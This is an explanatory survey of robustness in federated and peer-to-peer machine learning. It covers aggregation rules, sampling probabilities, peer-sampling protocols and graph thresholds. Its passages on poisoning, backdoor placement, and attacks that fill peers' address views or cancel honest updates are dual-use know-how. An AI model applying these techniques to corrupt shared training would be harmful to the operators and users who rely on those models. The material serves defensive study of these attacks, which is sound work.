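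A distance rule accepts any update within a threshold distance of a reference point. To be fully robust and still useful, it would have to accept every harmless update and no malicious one. But a participant who could choose such a reference point and threshold would already know what good updates look like, and could search for them and train a good model alone. Anyone who still has something to learn must therefore either accept some malicious updates or reject some useful honest ones. Small malicious updates that the rule accepts can also add up. With a threshold of 1, an attacker can move the model a distance of 50 in about 50 rounds.

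Rules that test behaviour seem more promising, since they measure harm directly. For instance, a participant might compare the model's error rate with and without a given update, but it can run this test only on its own data. If those data represent the whole task well, the participant could have trained a good model from them and gains little by collaborating. Otherwise, the test is unreliable on the parts of the task that its data cover poorly, which is where it most needs help.

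This second argument is weaker than it looks, because judging a model usually takes far less data than training one. A thousand representative examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within about three percentage points. But a single update may change the error rate by much less than that, and adding more examples of familiar inputs doesn't help a participant judge how the model handles kinds of input that participant has never seen.

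In one experiment, Raynal and Troncoso gave one of ten participants varying amounts of handwritten-digit data and counted an update as malicious if it did harm when tested on the full dataset. As the participant's data grew, it judged updates better and had less to gain from the others. With a representative tenth of the training images, it still accepted 32% of the harmful updates under one rule and 37% under another. Nobody was trying to deceive it, so a real attacker would probably get a larger share accepted.

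Raynal and Troncoso tested three distance rules against an attack that tries to cancel the honest updates and drive every parameter to zero. One was Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum scores best, and the other two shorten or reject long updates. With 2 attackers among 20 participants and uneven data, the honest participants did not learn to read digits under any of the three rules. With similar data they did learn, but their models still drifted towards the attackers' target. Raynal and Troncoso expect that the attack would eventually succeed, but they are extrapolating from 50 passes of training.

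Raising the threshold of one of the rules sped up learning but gave attackers more control. At 0.5, attackers made little progress, but participants learned nothing even without an attack. At 5, participants learned quickly, but an attack gave the attackers almost complete control within 50 passes. When participants instead calculated the threshold from one another's updates, attackers could nearly triple it.

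The most worrying result comes from models that predict diabetes from medical records. With 2 attackers among 10 participants, the models predicted that no patient had diabetes. Their error rate was only 32%, because 68% of the people in the test data did not have it. This equalled the best result in the study whose set-up the experiment copied, which made the defence appear to have worked. In a driving task with 1 attacker among 11 participants, the models trained with two of the rules always steered straight ahead. However, their training lasted only a tenth as long as in the original study, so the attack may not explain the whole increase in error.

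A good reply to the argument about distance is that a robust rule only has to produce something close to the honest average, not identify malicious updates. The κ inequality ensures this even when the rule uses some of the attackers' updates. Small manipulations also don't simply add up, because the honest gradients grow as the model moves away from a good solution, pushing it back until they balance the manipulations. This is why the bound in *Fixing by Mixing* holds for any number of rounds, even if the attackers are active in all of them.

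Two of the three distance rules in the experiments also lack this guarantee. If all honest updates are identical, their variance is zero, and the κ inequality requires the rule to return exactly that update. A rule that only shortens or rejects long updates can't do this, because an attacker can shift the average by sending a short update that differs from the rest. The results for those two rules therefore don't count against rules with a finite κ. Raynal and Troncoso have shown that perfect filtering is incompatible with learning from others, but this doesn't imply that robust rules offer no protection.

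Still, a bounded error may be too large to be useful. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues compared their upper bound with the error measured when training on a small regression problem. Once more than a quarter of the participants were malicious, the bound was higher than the loss before training, so an untrained model would have satisfied it. They attribute this to loose constants in the proof, since the measured error followed a curve of similar shape at a much lower level.

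The acceptable error depends on the use. Raynal and Troncoso suggest that some risk of manipulation may be tolerable in advertising but not in health care or self-driving cars. To rely on one of these bounds, a hospital would first have to translate ε into missed diagnoses, and the theorems don't provide a way to do that.

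## The probability that attackers outnumber honest participants in a random sample

An aggregation rule combines only the updates that arrive in one round, and these often come from a small sample of the participants. A server may draw 10 of its 100 clients, or a peer may fetch 15 models from a network of 100. The share of attackers can then be much higher in the sample than in the whole system. Even when only 10% of participants are attackers, some samples will have an attacker majority, and no robust rule works on those.

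### Counting the possible samples

Suppose three of ten participants are attackers and a server draws three participants at random. There are 120 possible samples. Exactly two attackers appear in 21 of them, because there are 3 ways to choose two of the three attackers and 7 ways to choose one of the seven honest participants. One more sample contains all three attackers. Attackers therefore have a majority in 22 of 120 samples, or 18.3%.

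With n participants, b of them malicious, and a sample of s, the probability of drawing exactly k attackers is

P(X = k) = C(b, k) × C(n − b, s − k) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution. It applies when nobody can be drawn twice. If the server could draw the same participant again, the chance of an attacker majority in the example would be 21.6%. It is lower without repeats because each attacker drawn leaves fewer to draw.

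Chen and colleagues use a calculation of this kind to argue that many experiments assume an unrealistically strong attacker. In their example, a server draws 10 of 100 clients, and an attacker wants a 99% chance of controlling at least four of those drawn. They conclude that the attacker must control 71 of the 100 clients, which is correct if the server can draw the same client more than once. If the server draws 10 different clients, 69 are enough.

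The 99% requirement affects the argument, while the correction hardly does. An attacker with 20 malicious clients gets at least four into the sample in 11% of rounds, or about 55 times in 500 rounds. An attacker who can wait for a favourable round therefore needs far fewer than 69 malicious clients.

Their other calculation, the 0.001% chance of attacking in five rounds running, holds for one given client, as explained earlier. The chance rises steeply with the number of clients the attacker controls:

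| Malicious clients among 100 | At least one drawn in a given round | At least one drawn in all of five given rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 67% | 13% |
| 20 | 90% | 61% |

Chen and colleagues regard 20% as a high malicious fraction, and their claim that attackers are "almost impossible" to find in the majority of a sample is right at 1%. The disagreement is therefore about how many clients an attacker can take over, which the sampling formula can't determine.

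### From one sample to a whole training run

The earlier formula for the risk over a whole run, 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ, requires independent rounds. The union bound works even when rounds depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If a single sample is bad with probability q, a server that draws one sample in each of T rounds gets a bad one with probability at most T × q. In a peer network where each of the n − b honest nodes draws its own sample every round, the limit is (n − b) × T × q. The bound is nearly exact when the total is small.

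*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* applies this to a server that samples clients. In the simplest case, the server draws one client per round, so a malicious client controls any round in which it is drawn. The probability that no malicious client is drawn in T rounds is (1 − b/n)ᵀ. With 1% malicious clients and 500 rounds, this probability is 0.7%.

Larger samples help quickly. Write β for the malicious fraction b/n. For an honest majority, the bound used in the paper simplifies to

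P(at least half the sample is malicious) ≤ (4β(1 − β))^(s/2)

At β = 10%, the right side is 0.6ˢ, so each additional client multiplies it by 0.6. The factor is 0.8 at 20% malicious, 0.92 at 30% and 0.98 at 40%, where an additional client hardly helps. (An even split counts as a failure, since no rule survives at one half.)

Combining this with the union bound gives a sufficient sample size. With 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, 500 rounds and a 99% chance of success, the paper's formula gives 57 clients per round. Summing the exact hypergeometric probabilities instead shows that 29 are enough. The paper also proves that, when the number of clients is large, the formula overestimates the required sample size by at most a constant factor. That constant is so large that, for these values, the proof rules out only samples of three clients or fewer.

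In an experiment on handwritten characters with the same 150 clients, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30, which agrees well with the exact count. With samples of 10, attackers make up at least half the sample in about 14 of the 500 rounds. With samples of 20, this happens in 0.6 rounds on average, so nearly half of all runs would contain at least one such round. Samples with a narrow honest majority probably did damage too, because a rule set to tolerate almost half its inputs being malicious can guarantee very little accuracy.

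Larger samples also improve accuracy, up to a point. With 1,000 clients, 200 of them malicious, and the same 500 rounds, a server that samples 57 clients has to allow for 28 attackers (49% of the sample), while one that samples 186 has to allow for 65 (35%). The share is still 20% if the server uses all 1,000 clients. With the best rules, the remaining error is roughly proportional to this share, so sampling more than about 186 clients adds little protection, which the paper calls a diminishing return.

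### Why peers should pull rather than push

El Mrini and colleagues extend the calculation to networks without a server. In their method, Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning, each honest node takes a gradient step, fetches the models of s random peers, and uses a robust rule to combine them with its own.

In an earlier version, Epidemic Learning, each node instead pushed its model to s random recipients. This works when all nodes are honest, but an attacker can ignore the limit and send to everyone.

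With 100 nodes, 10 of them malicious, and s = 15, pushing would bring an honest node about 13.5 models from honest peers and 10 from attackers. Attackers would then supply 41% of the models it combines in an average round, including its own. If the node fetches the models itself, it receives 1.5 from attackers on average, or 9.5% of the total. The difference grows with the size of the network. Among 100,000 nodes with 10,000 attackers and s = 30, pushing would bring each node about 27 honest models and up to 10,000 malicious ones.

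Pulling lets an attacker hold up training by answering late or not at all. The method avoids this by assuming a common clock and prompt replies. El Mrini and colleagues leave open the case where honest nodes may also be slow.

### The effective adversarial fraction

A designer must set the rule in advance to withstand the worst sample that any honest node draws in any round, so the designer needs a bound on the number of attackers in a sample, not the average. El Mrini and colleagues write b̂ for a number of attackers that, with high probability, no sample exceeds during the whole run. They call b̂/(s + 1) the effective adversarial fraction, where the 1 counts the node's own model.

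The main example uses n = 100, b = 10, s = 15 and T = 200. Setting b̂ = 7 gives an attacker fraction of 7/16, or about 0.44. Eight attackers would be half of the 16 models, so the guarantee fails if any node ever draws eight or more.

Each honest node samples 15 of the other 99 nodes, 10 of which are malicious. The hypergeometric formula gives a probability of about 1.47 in a million that a sample contains eight or more attackers, which is a majority. The 90 honest nodes draw 18,000 samples in 200 rounds, so the union bound on the probability of at least one such sample is 18,000 × 0.00000147, or about 2.6%.

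Fetching models from 14 peers instead of 15 would have lowered the failure probability to 1.3%, and fetching from 16 would have lowered it to 0.1%. An odd number of peers makes the total number of models even, which allows a tie. At s = 15, eight attackers out of 16 are enough for a failure, whereas at s = 16 it takes nine out of 17.

The risk rises steeply with the number of attackers, but not all at once. The chance that some node draws at least eight attackers is about 9% with 11 attackers and 92% with 15. This rise is more gradual than El Mrini and colleagues imply when they write that with more than 10 attackers the effective adversarial fraction exceeds one half and robust aggregation fails. A bad draw also affects only one node in one round. The attackers can replace that node's model, but its peers may later filter out the damage, just as they filter out a malicious model.

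### Why the sample grows so slowly

The required sample size grows logarithmically with the network. The number of samples drawn in a run grows in proportion to the network, while each peer added to a sample multiplies the chance of a bad sample by a constant factor, about 0.6 when 10% of nodes are malicious. A network ten times larger draws ten times as many samples, and adding four or five peers to each sample offsets this, since 0.6 to the power of 4.5 is about one tenth.

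The table gives the smallest number of peers that keeps the union bound over 200 rounds below 1%, calculated from the hypergeometric distribution. For comparison, it also gives the number that would guarantee an honest majority.

| Nodes | Malicious nodes | Random peers for 99% | Peers for certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 24 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 2,000 |
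| 100,000 | 10,000 | 34 | 20,000 |

Random sampling saves little in a network of 100 but reduces communication almost 600-fold in a network of 100,000.

El Mrini and colleagues simulated the largest case with 30 peers, and every honest node had an honest majority throughout five runs of 200 rounds. (They give the number of honest nodes as 80,000, but with 10% malicious it is 90,000.) The union bound for this setting still allows a failure probability of about 6.5%. The simulations don't contradict that figure, because at that rate five runs would all finish without a failure 72% of the time. Their procedure for choosing s and b̂ has the same limitation, because it simulates the draws a few times and takes the largest number of attackers seen, without estimating how likely a larger number is. Adding up the probabilities directly takes very little computation and shows that 34 peers bring the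 risk below 1%.

The required sample size grows slowly only if the malicious fraction stays fixed. If 20% of the 100,000 nodes are malicious, the bound from the previous section on server sampling requires about 95 peers. This rises to about 240 at 30% and about 1,000 at 40%.

### What an honest majority does not guarantee

To tolerate the worst sample, with 7 attackers among 16 models, a trimmed mean must discard 14 of the 16 values of each parameter in every round. The average sample contains only one or two attackers, so most of the discarded values come from honest participants. The error that remains after training is also proportional to the effective adversarial fraction, which is 0.44 here, rather than to the 10% of attackers in the network.

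The convergence proof needs much more than an honest majority. It relies on the condition

κ + 1/h < 1/6

where h = s + 1 − b̂ is the number of honest models guaranteed in each sample and κ is the robustness measure introduced earlier. The lower limit on κ given earlier becomes b̂/(s + 1 − 2b̂) here. For 7 attackers among 16 models it is 3.5, more than twenty times too large. In general the condition can hold only if the effective adversarial fraction is below one eighth. Among 100,000 nodes with 10% attackers, that would take samples of more than 5,000 peers. The number still grows only logarithmically in very large networks, but it is nowhere near 34. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so a sharper proof might manage with less.

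None of the main experiments met the condition, but the method still worked. El Mrini and colleagues trained on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The attackers used three published attacks. Before composing their own models, they saw the honest models that a node had fetched. The nodes defended themselves with nearest neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean.

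| Data | Nodes | Malicious | Peers per round | Rounds | Effective adversarial fraction | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 100 | 10 | 15 | 200 | 0.44 | very high |
| MNIST | 30 | 6 | 15 | 200 | 0.375 | very high |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 2,000 | 0.43 | close to 75% |

On CIFAR-10, fetching 6 models per round worked as well as fetching all 19, which is good evidence that nodes can avoid most of the communication. With the same number of messages, the method also withstood attacks better than methods that fix each node's neighbours, particularly when nodes had few neighbours.

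However, the experiments provide little evidence about the risk of a bad sample. Six attackers can never make up half of 16 models, nor three attackers half of seven, so an honest majority was certain in two of the three settings. In the third, the chance of a bad sample was 2.6% per run, and El Mrini and colleagues ran it with two random seeds. They did test whether the rule works on samples close to its limit. On CIFAR-10, a node draws all three attackers about 2% of the time, or in some 700 samples over the run.

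### When attackers can influence the draw

Every probability so far assumes that each participant is equally likely to be drawn and that attackers can't influence the choice. *Giskard* (2026), which uses random committees for decentralised learning, explicitly assumes that the attackers are fixed before an unpredictable random seed selects the committees. Its proof combines the hypergeometric distribution with a union bound over all committees. Attackers who could take over participants after the draw would only need to take over enough members of one committee to control it.

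In Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning, each honest node picks its own peers at random. Attackers may know who has picked whom, and different nodes may be malicious in different rounds. But to pick uniformly, a node needs a complete list of participants and a way to reach all of them. Large networks whose members come and go rarely have such a list.

Nodes in these networks use a peer-sampling protocol instead. Each keeps a short list of addresses, called its view, and refreshes it by exchanging addresses with other nodes. *Brahms* (Bortnikov, Gurevich and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways to fill these views with attackers. Malicious nodes can flood honest ones with their own addresses, and they can list only attackers when an honest node asks them for addresses.

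The false replies alone can ruin a simple protocol. Suppose each node replaces its view every round with addresses fetched from peers in its current view. A new address is honest only if the node asked an honest peer and that peer passed on an honest address, so the share of honest addresses is squared every round. A share of 90% falls to 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and then 3% over five rounds. Pulling models does not protect nodes that got their peers' addresses from attackers.

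Brahms limits flooding by making each message require effort to send, for example by having the sender solve a computational puzzle. It also corrects the bias in the addresses a node receives. The node picks a secret random function that turns every address into a number, and remembers the address that has produced the lowest number so far. Repeating an address therefore doesn't make it more likely to be chosen, and once the node has received every participant's address, each is equally likely to be the one it remembers. Nodes feed some of these remembered addresses back into their views, which keeps attackers from isolating a node that has been in the network long enough. The method assumes that each participant has only one identity.

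Auvolat, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *BASALT*, use random functions of this kind for every place in the view and replace them regularly, so that the node keeps drawing new peers. They assume that attackers can send as many messages as they like. In a simplified model of the protocol, the malicious share of a view settles at

B = ½ × (1 + f − √((1 − f)² − 2ρf(1 − f)n/v²))

where f is the malicious fraction of the network, v is the size of the view and ρ is the number of new peers a node draws per exchange of addresses. With 10,000 nodes, 10% of them malicious, views of 100 addresses and ρ = 1, the attackers' share is 15.3%. Doubling the view brings it down to 11.3%.

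Auvolat and colleagues call such shares close to optimal, which is true for passing on messages, but in learning a few percentage points can matter a great deal. In a network of 10,000 nodes where each node samples 30 random peers per round, the probability of failure over 200 rounds is 0.6% if 10% of the peers are malicious, and 94% if each peer is instead malicious with probability 15.3%, independently of the others. A designer would therefore have to calculate s from the attackers' share of the views rather than their share of the network.

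*GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) points out that BASALT limits the attackers' share only on average over many rounds. In a single round the share can be far above the average, and poisoned models accepted in that round then spread from node to node. In GRANITE's own method, each node keeps a growing record of the addresses it has met, which gradually reduces the attackers' share of its view. The node estimates this share in every round and adjusts how many models its robust rule filters out. Training converged with up to 30% malicious nodes, and with as few as a ninth of the connections that the theory behind the robust rules requires.

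However, records of past behaviour give attackers something new to exploit. The protocol proposed in *AUPE* (2026) counts how often a node has heard each address and gives less weight to the frequent ones. *Hopper* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere, 2026) defeats it by having the attackers behave well at first. Suppose a node has heard every address 200 times before the attackers make their addresses ten times as frequent as honest ones. By the time the node has heard each honest address 20 more times, it has heard each malicious one 200 more times, which brings the totals to 220 and 400. The malicious addresses therefore look less than twice as common as the honest ones.

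Mukam and colleagues simulated this attack on 1,000 nodes, with 10,000 rounds of good behaviour beforehand. With 20% malicious nodes, the attackers' share of views under the older protocol jumped from 20% to about 68%. Hopper, their replacement, halves its counts whenever its memory fills up, so that old behaviour counts for less. It recovered within a few hundred rounds, but not always completely:

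| Malicious nodes in the network | Malicious addresses in views under Hopper |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | about 26% |
| 30% | about 47% |
| 40% | about 70% |

Mukam and colleagues didn't train a model on top of the protocol, so the effect on learning is unknown. But the sampling formulas show that fetching more models isn't a practical remedy at the higher malicious fractions. When 47% of the addresses are malicious, a sample would have to be larger than the whole network of 1,000 to reliably have an honest majority. At 70%, fetching more models makes an attacker majority more likely.

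## How the attackers' position in the network changes the threshold

In many peer-to-peer systems, each node exchanges models with the same few neighbours throughout training, rather than with new peers sampled at random each round. The number of attackers in the whole network is then a poor predictor of how many of a given node's neighbours are attackers.

If four malicious nodes in a ring of 100 are side by side, only two honest nodes have a malicious neighbour. If the four are far apart, eight honest nodes have one, and the honest nodes are split into four groups that can reach one another only through an attacker. The malicious fraction is 4% in both cases, but no aggregation rule can help in the second, because the attackers can block or alter everything that passes between the groups.

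### A threshold that depends on the graph

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) derives a threshold from two quantities. The first, written *a* here, is the largest total weight that any honest node gives to its malicious neighbours. If every line has weight 1, *a* is the largest number of malicious neighbours that any honest node has. The second is the algebraic connectivity of the honest graph, which is the graph left after deleting the attackers and their lines.

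Algebraic connectivity, written μ, measures how hard a network is to split. It is zero if the network is already in separate pieces and small if there is a bottleneck. To calculate it, give every node a number so that the numbers add up to zero. Then add up the squared differences along all the lines and divide by the sum of the squared numbers. The algebraic connectivity is the smallest result that any choice of numbers can produce:

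μ = min Σ_lines wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σᵢ xᵢ²

In matrix terms, μ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian. In the ring of A, B, C and D from the first section, with lines of weight 1, we can assign 1 to A and B and −1 to C and D. Two lines then join unequal numbers, which gives (4 + 4)/4 = 2. No other allowed choice gives less, so μ is 2. If all four nodes have lines to one another, four lines join unequal numbers and μ is 4. The numbers represent disagreement between the nodes' models, so μ measures how strongly the honest lines reduce the disagreement that is hardest to remove.

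Gaucher and colleagues count a method as robust if an exchange of models always brings the honest nodes' models closer, on average, to the average of those models before the exchange. They prove that no method can guarantee this from a and μ alone when 2a ≥ μ. They give a practical rule, CS₊, that guarantees it whenever 4a < μ.

Under CS₊, a node takes the differences between its neighbours' models and its own, shortens the longest ones, and moves part of the way towards their sum. When all lines have weight 1, it shortens any difference longer than the 2a-th longest to that length. Suppose a is 1, and a node at 0 has honest neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a malicious neighbour that sends 100. The second-longest difference is 4, so the node counts the 100 as 4. The differences then sum to 14, compared with 110 without shortening and 10 from the honest neighbours alone.

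The conditions look very different for a fully connected network and a ring:

| Lines among ten honest nodes | μ | No guarantee once a reaches | CS₊ guaranteed while a is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every node joined to every other | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Ring | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.095 |

In a fully connected network, μ equals the number of honest nodes. The condition 2a < μ then means that fewer than a third of all nodes can be malicious, and CS₊ needs fewer than a fifth. As with Byzantine broadcast, the limit is one third even when messages arrive on time, because an attacker can send different values to different neighbours. If nodes cannot wait for late messages, the condition for CS₊ tightens to 8a < μ, or fewer than a ninth of all nodes.

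On the ring, a single malicious neighbour is five times the limit. Suppose a node holds 0, its honest neighbour sends 10 and its malicious neighbour sends 0. Only the malicious neighbour's value matches the node's own, and the node cannot tell which neighbour is malicious.

The proof of the general limit extends this example to three groups of nodes. Every node has lines to its whole group and to k nodes in each of the other two. Group 1 holds 0, group 2 holds 10, and the malicious group 3 repeats each group's value back to it, as C did to A and B in the earlier example with slow messages. Neither honest group can tell which of the other two is lying, so both keep their values. With 100 nodes per group and k = 5, each honest node has 104 honest neighbours and only 5 malicious ones, but the two honest groups' values never get closer. More lines within a group would not help, because the limit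 comes from the lines between groups.

The arrangement of the lines can therefore matter more than their number. Suppose 1,000 honest nodes have 20 honest neighbours each. If the nodes form a ring and each is joined to the ten nearest on either side, μ is about 0.015. If the lines join random pairs instead, μ is about 11, and it stays near that value in much larger networks. The random network satisfies 2a < μ with up to five malicious neighbours per node, and CS₊ is guaranteed to withstand two per node. On the ring, resistance to even one per node cannot be guaranteed.

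Gaucher and colleagues point out that the limit comes from the worst graph with a given μ. A particular network may tolerate more attackers, and a guarantee based on another property of the graph might show this. Gaucher and colleagues close the gap between 2a and 4a with a version of the rule that must know which neighbours are malicious. Whether a practical rule can do the same is an open question. CS₊ still improves greatly on earlier guarantees. In a fully connected network with 100 honest nodes, a 2023 method by Wu, Chen and Ling is guaranteed to withstand one attacker, while CS₊ is guaranteed to withstand 24.

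Even below the threshold, the final model may be inaccurate. With ten honest nodes and one attacker, all connected, a single exchange under CS₊ cuts the average squared distance from the honest average by at least 60%. Further exchanges bring the honest nodes into agreement, but each one gives the attacker another chance to shift them. The bound on the total squared shift is about three times the honest nodes' initial variance, so the guarantee no longer rules out that they end up worse off than if they had not communicated.

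Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack that finds the bottleneck and pushes apart the nodes on either side. They tried it on 26 honest nodes in two groups of 13, with μ = 16. When the nodes learned to read handwritten digits, the attack hurt three older methods more than two earlier attacks did, while CS₊ withstood it well. They ran each setting only once.

### Accuracy next to an attacker

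Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* that if nodes simply average their models with their neighbours', one malicious node can shift any other node's model by any amount, however many steps away it is. Each honest node on the path divides the attacker's change by its number of neighbours plus one, so the attacker only has to send a large enough change. If every node has four neighbours, shifting a node three steps away by 0.3 takes a change of 0.3 × 5³ = 37.5, which moves the first node on the path by 7.5 and the second by 1.5. A robust rule would probably discard or shorten a change that large, so the attacker would have to send smaller ones, and its position would start to matter.

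Guo and colleagues also proposed a defence that they say withstands any number of malicious nodes. This is possible only because each node tests its neighbours' models on its own training data instead of relying on messages alone. Guo and colleagues assume that all nodes' data come from the same source.

*Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues, September 2024) reports an experiment on how much direct contact with attackers matters under different aggregation rules. It used 20 nodes in a ring, two of them malicious, with each node connected to the four nearest on either side. The nodes had similar data and trained for ten rounds to recognise handwritten digits. The table gives the average accuracy of honest nodes by number of malicious neighbours. In the "noise" attack, malicious nodes add random numbers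 to their parameters. In the "reversed" attack, they send the average honest model multiplied by −0.5.

| Rule | Attack | 0 malicious neighbours | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | none | 97.5% | 96.9% | 94.6% |
| Mean | noise | 11.1% | 12.0% | 10.9% |
| Trimmed mean | noise | 11.1% | 12.0% | 10.9% |
| Median | noise | 97.1% | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Clustering | noise | 97.5% | 10.4% | 9.9% |
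| Krum | reversed | 96.1% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Multi-Krum | reversed | 97.4% | 95.3% | 87.1% |
| WFAgg | noise | 97.5% | 96.6% | 94.9% |

(Clustering sorts the models into two groups by similarity and averages the larger group. WFAgg, the method that Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues propose, combines several filters.)

Under the plain mean, the attack harmed every node, as Guo and colleagues' result suggests. Under clustering and Krum, it harmed only the attackers' direct neighbours, which did no better than guessing while the rest learned normally. An average over all honest nodes would hide this difference. Nodes with two malicious neighbours scored about three points lower even without an attack, so small gaps in the last column are not evidence of harm.

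The trimmed mean probably failed because a setting that is safe for the whole network can give a single node no protection. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues set the rule to drop the top and bottom 10% of values. A server with 20 clients drops two values at each end, and with a server the rule reached 98% under the same attack. A node with eight neighbours would have to drop 0.8 of a value at each end, which presumably rounds down to none, and the results are almost identical to those of the plain mean.

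Several rules did well here even though the network is past Gaucher and colleagues' limit. The full graph has an algebraic connectivity of about 2.7, and removing the two attackers lowers it further below 2a, which is 4 because some honest nodes have two malicious neighbours. These results are consistent with the limit, since it concerns the worst graph and the worst attack, and the attacks here were simple.

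### Letting the attacker choose where to sit

Researchers have rarely let the attacker choose its positions. Gabrielli and Tolomei reviewed seven earlier papers and found that placement was mostly random or improvised. In one paper, the last-numbered nodes were malicious. In their own study from September 2026, Gabrielli and Tolomei searched for the most damaging positions.

Their search uses a score for how much of the honest nodes' models comes from attackers. Suppose D is malicious in the four-node ring with averaging weights of one third. A and C each get 1/3 of their new value directly from D and another 2/9 along two-step paths. B gets only the 2/9 along two-step paths. Adding each node's shares and averaging over the three honest nodes gives a two-round score of (5/9 + 2/9 + 5/9)/3, or 0.44. The search, which needs a map of the network but no training runs, adds attackers one at a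 time, each where it raises the score most, and then swaps single nodes until no swap raises the score further.

Gabrielli and Tolomei tested this on six kinds of network, each with 50 nodes, 5 of them malicious. Honest nodes had similar handwritten-digit data and combined models by plain weighted averaging for 30 rounds.

| Network | Accuracy lost, random positions | Accuracy lost, optimised | Backdoor success, random | Backdoor success, most neighbours | Backdoor success, optimised |
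| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten groups of five, joined in a ring | 18.2 points | 21.2 points | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Ten groups of five, more lines between groups | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| A few hubs with many neighbours | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Five loose communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 56.0% | 64.7% |
| Core of 10, periphery of 40 | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |
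| Lines only to nodes nearby on a map | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |

Placement makes little difference where all nodes have similar positions, as in the first two networks, but it can triple a backdoor's success rate where a few nodes are far better connected than the rest. Taking over the nodes with the most neighbours works nearly as well there. On the map-like network, this did no better than chance, probably because the best-connected nodes are close together and reach the same victims.

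Placement affected accuracy less than it affected the backdoor, but the untargeted attack was crude. Each attacker added a disturbance 64 times the size of its own model, which a robust rule would easily detect.

Gabrielli and Tolomei tested BALANCE, a defence in which each node accepts only models close to its own. They rebuilt two 20-node networks from the original BALANCE evaluation, with 4 malicious nodes in their original positions, and then moved only the attackers. This raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% on the random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% on the ring. In some cases BALANCE did worse than plain averaging, possibly because the filter rejected honest models while the backdoored ones stayed within the accepted distance.

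Attackers who sit apart on a ring cut the honest nodes into separate pieces, so μ is zero and no defence could offer a guarantee. The random network is a fairer test, and the defence failed almost completely there. A threshold measured with arbitrary positions therefore holds only for attackers who can't choose whom to compromise. Gabrielli and Tolomei's attacker also knows the whole network, which never changes. An attacker who knew only part of it would presumably do less damage.

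### The largest loss a limited attacker can cause

Instead of asking how many attackers a network tolerates, one can fix the attacker's means and ask how much damage is possible. Anand and Bastianello (2025), in *Security of Distributed Gradient Descent Against Byzantine Agents*, define a security metric for graphs in this way. One malicious node adds false values to what it sends, and another node acts as a monitor. The metric is the highest average loss that the attacker can cause over a fixed number of rounds under two constraints:

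1. The average square of the false values must equal a fixed budget.
2. The monitor's own model must not change so much from round to round that it raises an alarm.

Finding the exact maximum is hard, so Anand and Bastianello calculated upper and lower bounds for it. They compared three graphs of ten nodes over 30 rounds, using a model with one parameter and 100 random sets of bowl-shaped losses. The star, in which every other node connects only to the central one, appears to be the most vulnerable. The ring and the fully connected graph have nearly identical upper bounds, and the fully connected graph has the lowest lower bound.

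Anand and Bastianello conclude that an optimistic operator should prefer the fully connected graph, while a pessimistic one can treat it and the ring as equally robust. But both bounds apply to the same worst case, so a smaller lower bound means only that the maximum harm could be smaller, not that a typical attack does less harm. The comparison also changes both the graph and the monitor's distance from the attacker, because the monitor is next to the attacker in the fully connected graph but four nodes away in the ring.

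The metric also depends heavily on the budget. Anand and Bastianello prove that without a budget, a single attacker can cause unlimited loss without triggering the alarm, as long as the monitor is a different node. This result applies to plain averaging, and a robust rule would limit the false values even without a budget. The metric is therefore useful for comparing graphs under one set of assumptions, but its value for a given graph does not predict the damage to a real system.

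### Can peers be as robust as a server?

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, answer no. They argue that direct connections give an attacker four powers that a client of an honest server lacks:

1. It has more influence on each neighbour. A client among 1,000 supplies a thousandth of the server's average, but a peer supplies a fifth of the average of a node with four neighbours.
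2. It can send a different update to each neighbour, whereas a server receives one update and returns the same model to everyone.
3. It sees its neighbours' individual updates instead of only the combined model.
4. It can attack one victim and leave the others alone.

An attacker who knows what a victim receives from its other neighbours can cancel out those contributions and either substitute a model of the attacker's choice or leave the victim learning only from its own data. Raynal and colleagues tested both attacks with eight honest nodes and one malicious node. The honest nodes used self-centred clipping, which limits how far any neighbour can pull a node away from its own model. On a torus, a grid whose edges wrap round, accuracy on handwritten digits was 84% to 87% without an attack, depending on how the nodes set the limit. The replacement attack reduced it to 9.8%. The isolation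 attack left the victim at 9% to 15%, while the other nodes reached 49% to 62%.

An attacker has more influence in a sparse graph because fewer honest updates dilute the malicious one. In a test with plain averaging, Raynal and colleagues kept the attacker's number of neighbours fixed and added connections between honest nodes. The attack drove the honest models furthest apart on a ring and least far apart when all honest nodes were connected to each other. Connecting every participant to every other removes the difference in influence, but the number of messages then grows with the square of the network's size. The attacker can also still send each neighbour a different model. In a fully connected network of nine nodes, doing this with noisy models caused more harm than the equivalent attack in a system with a server.

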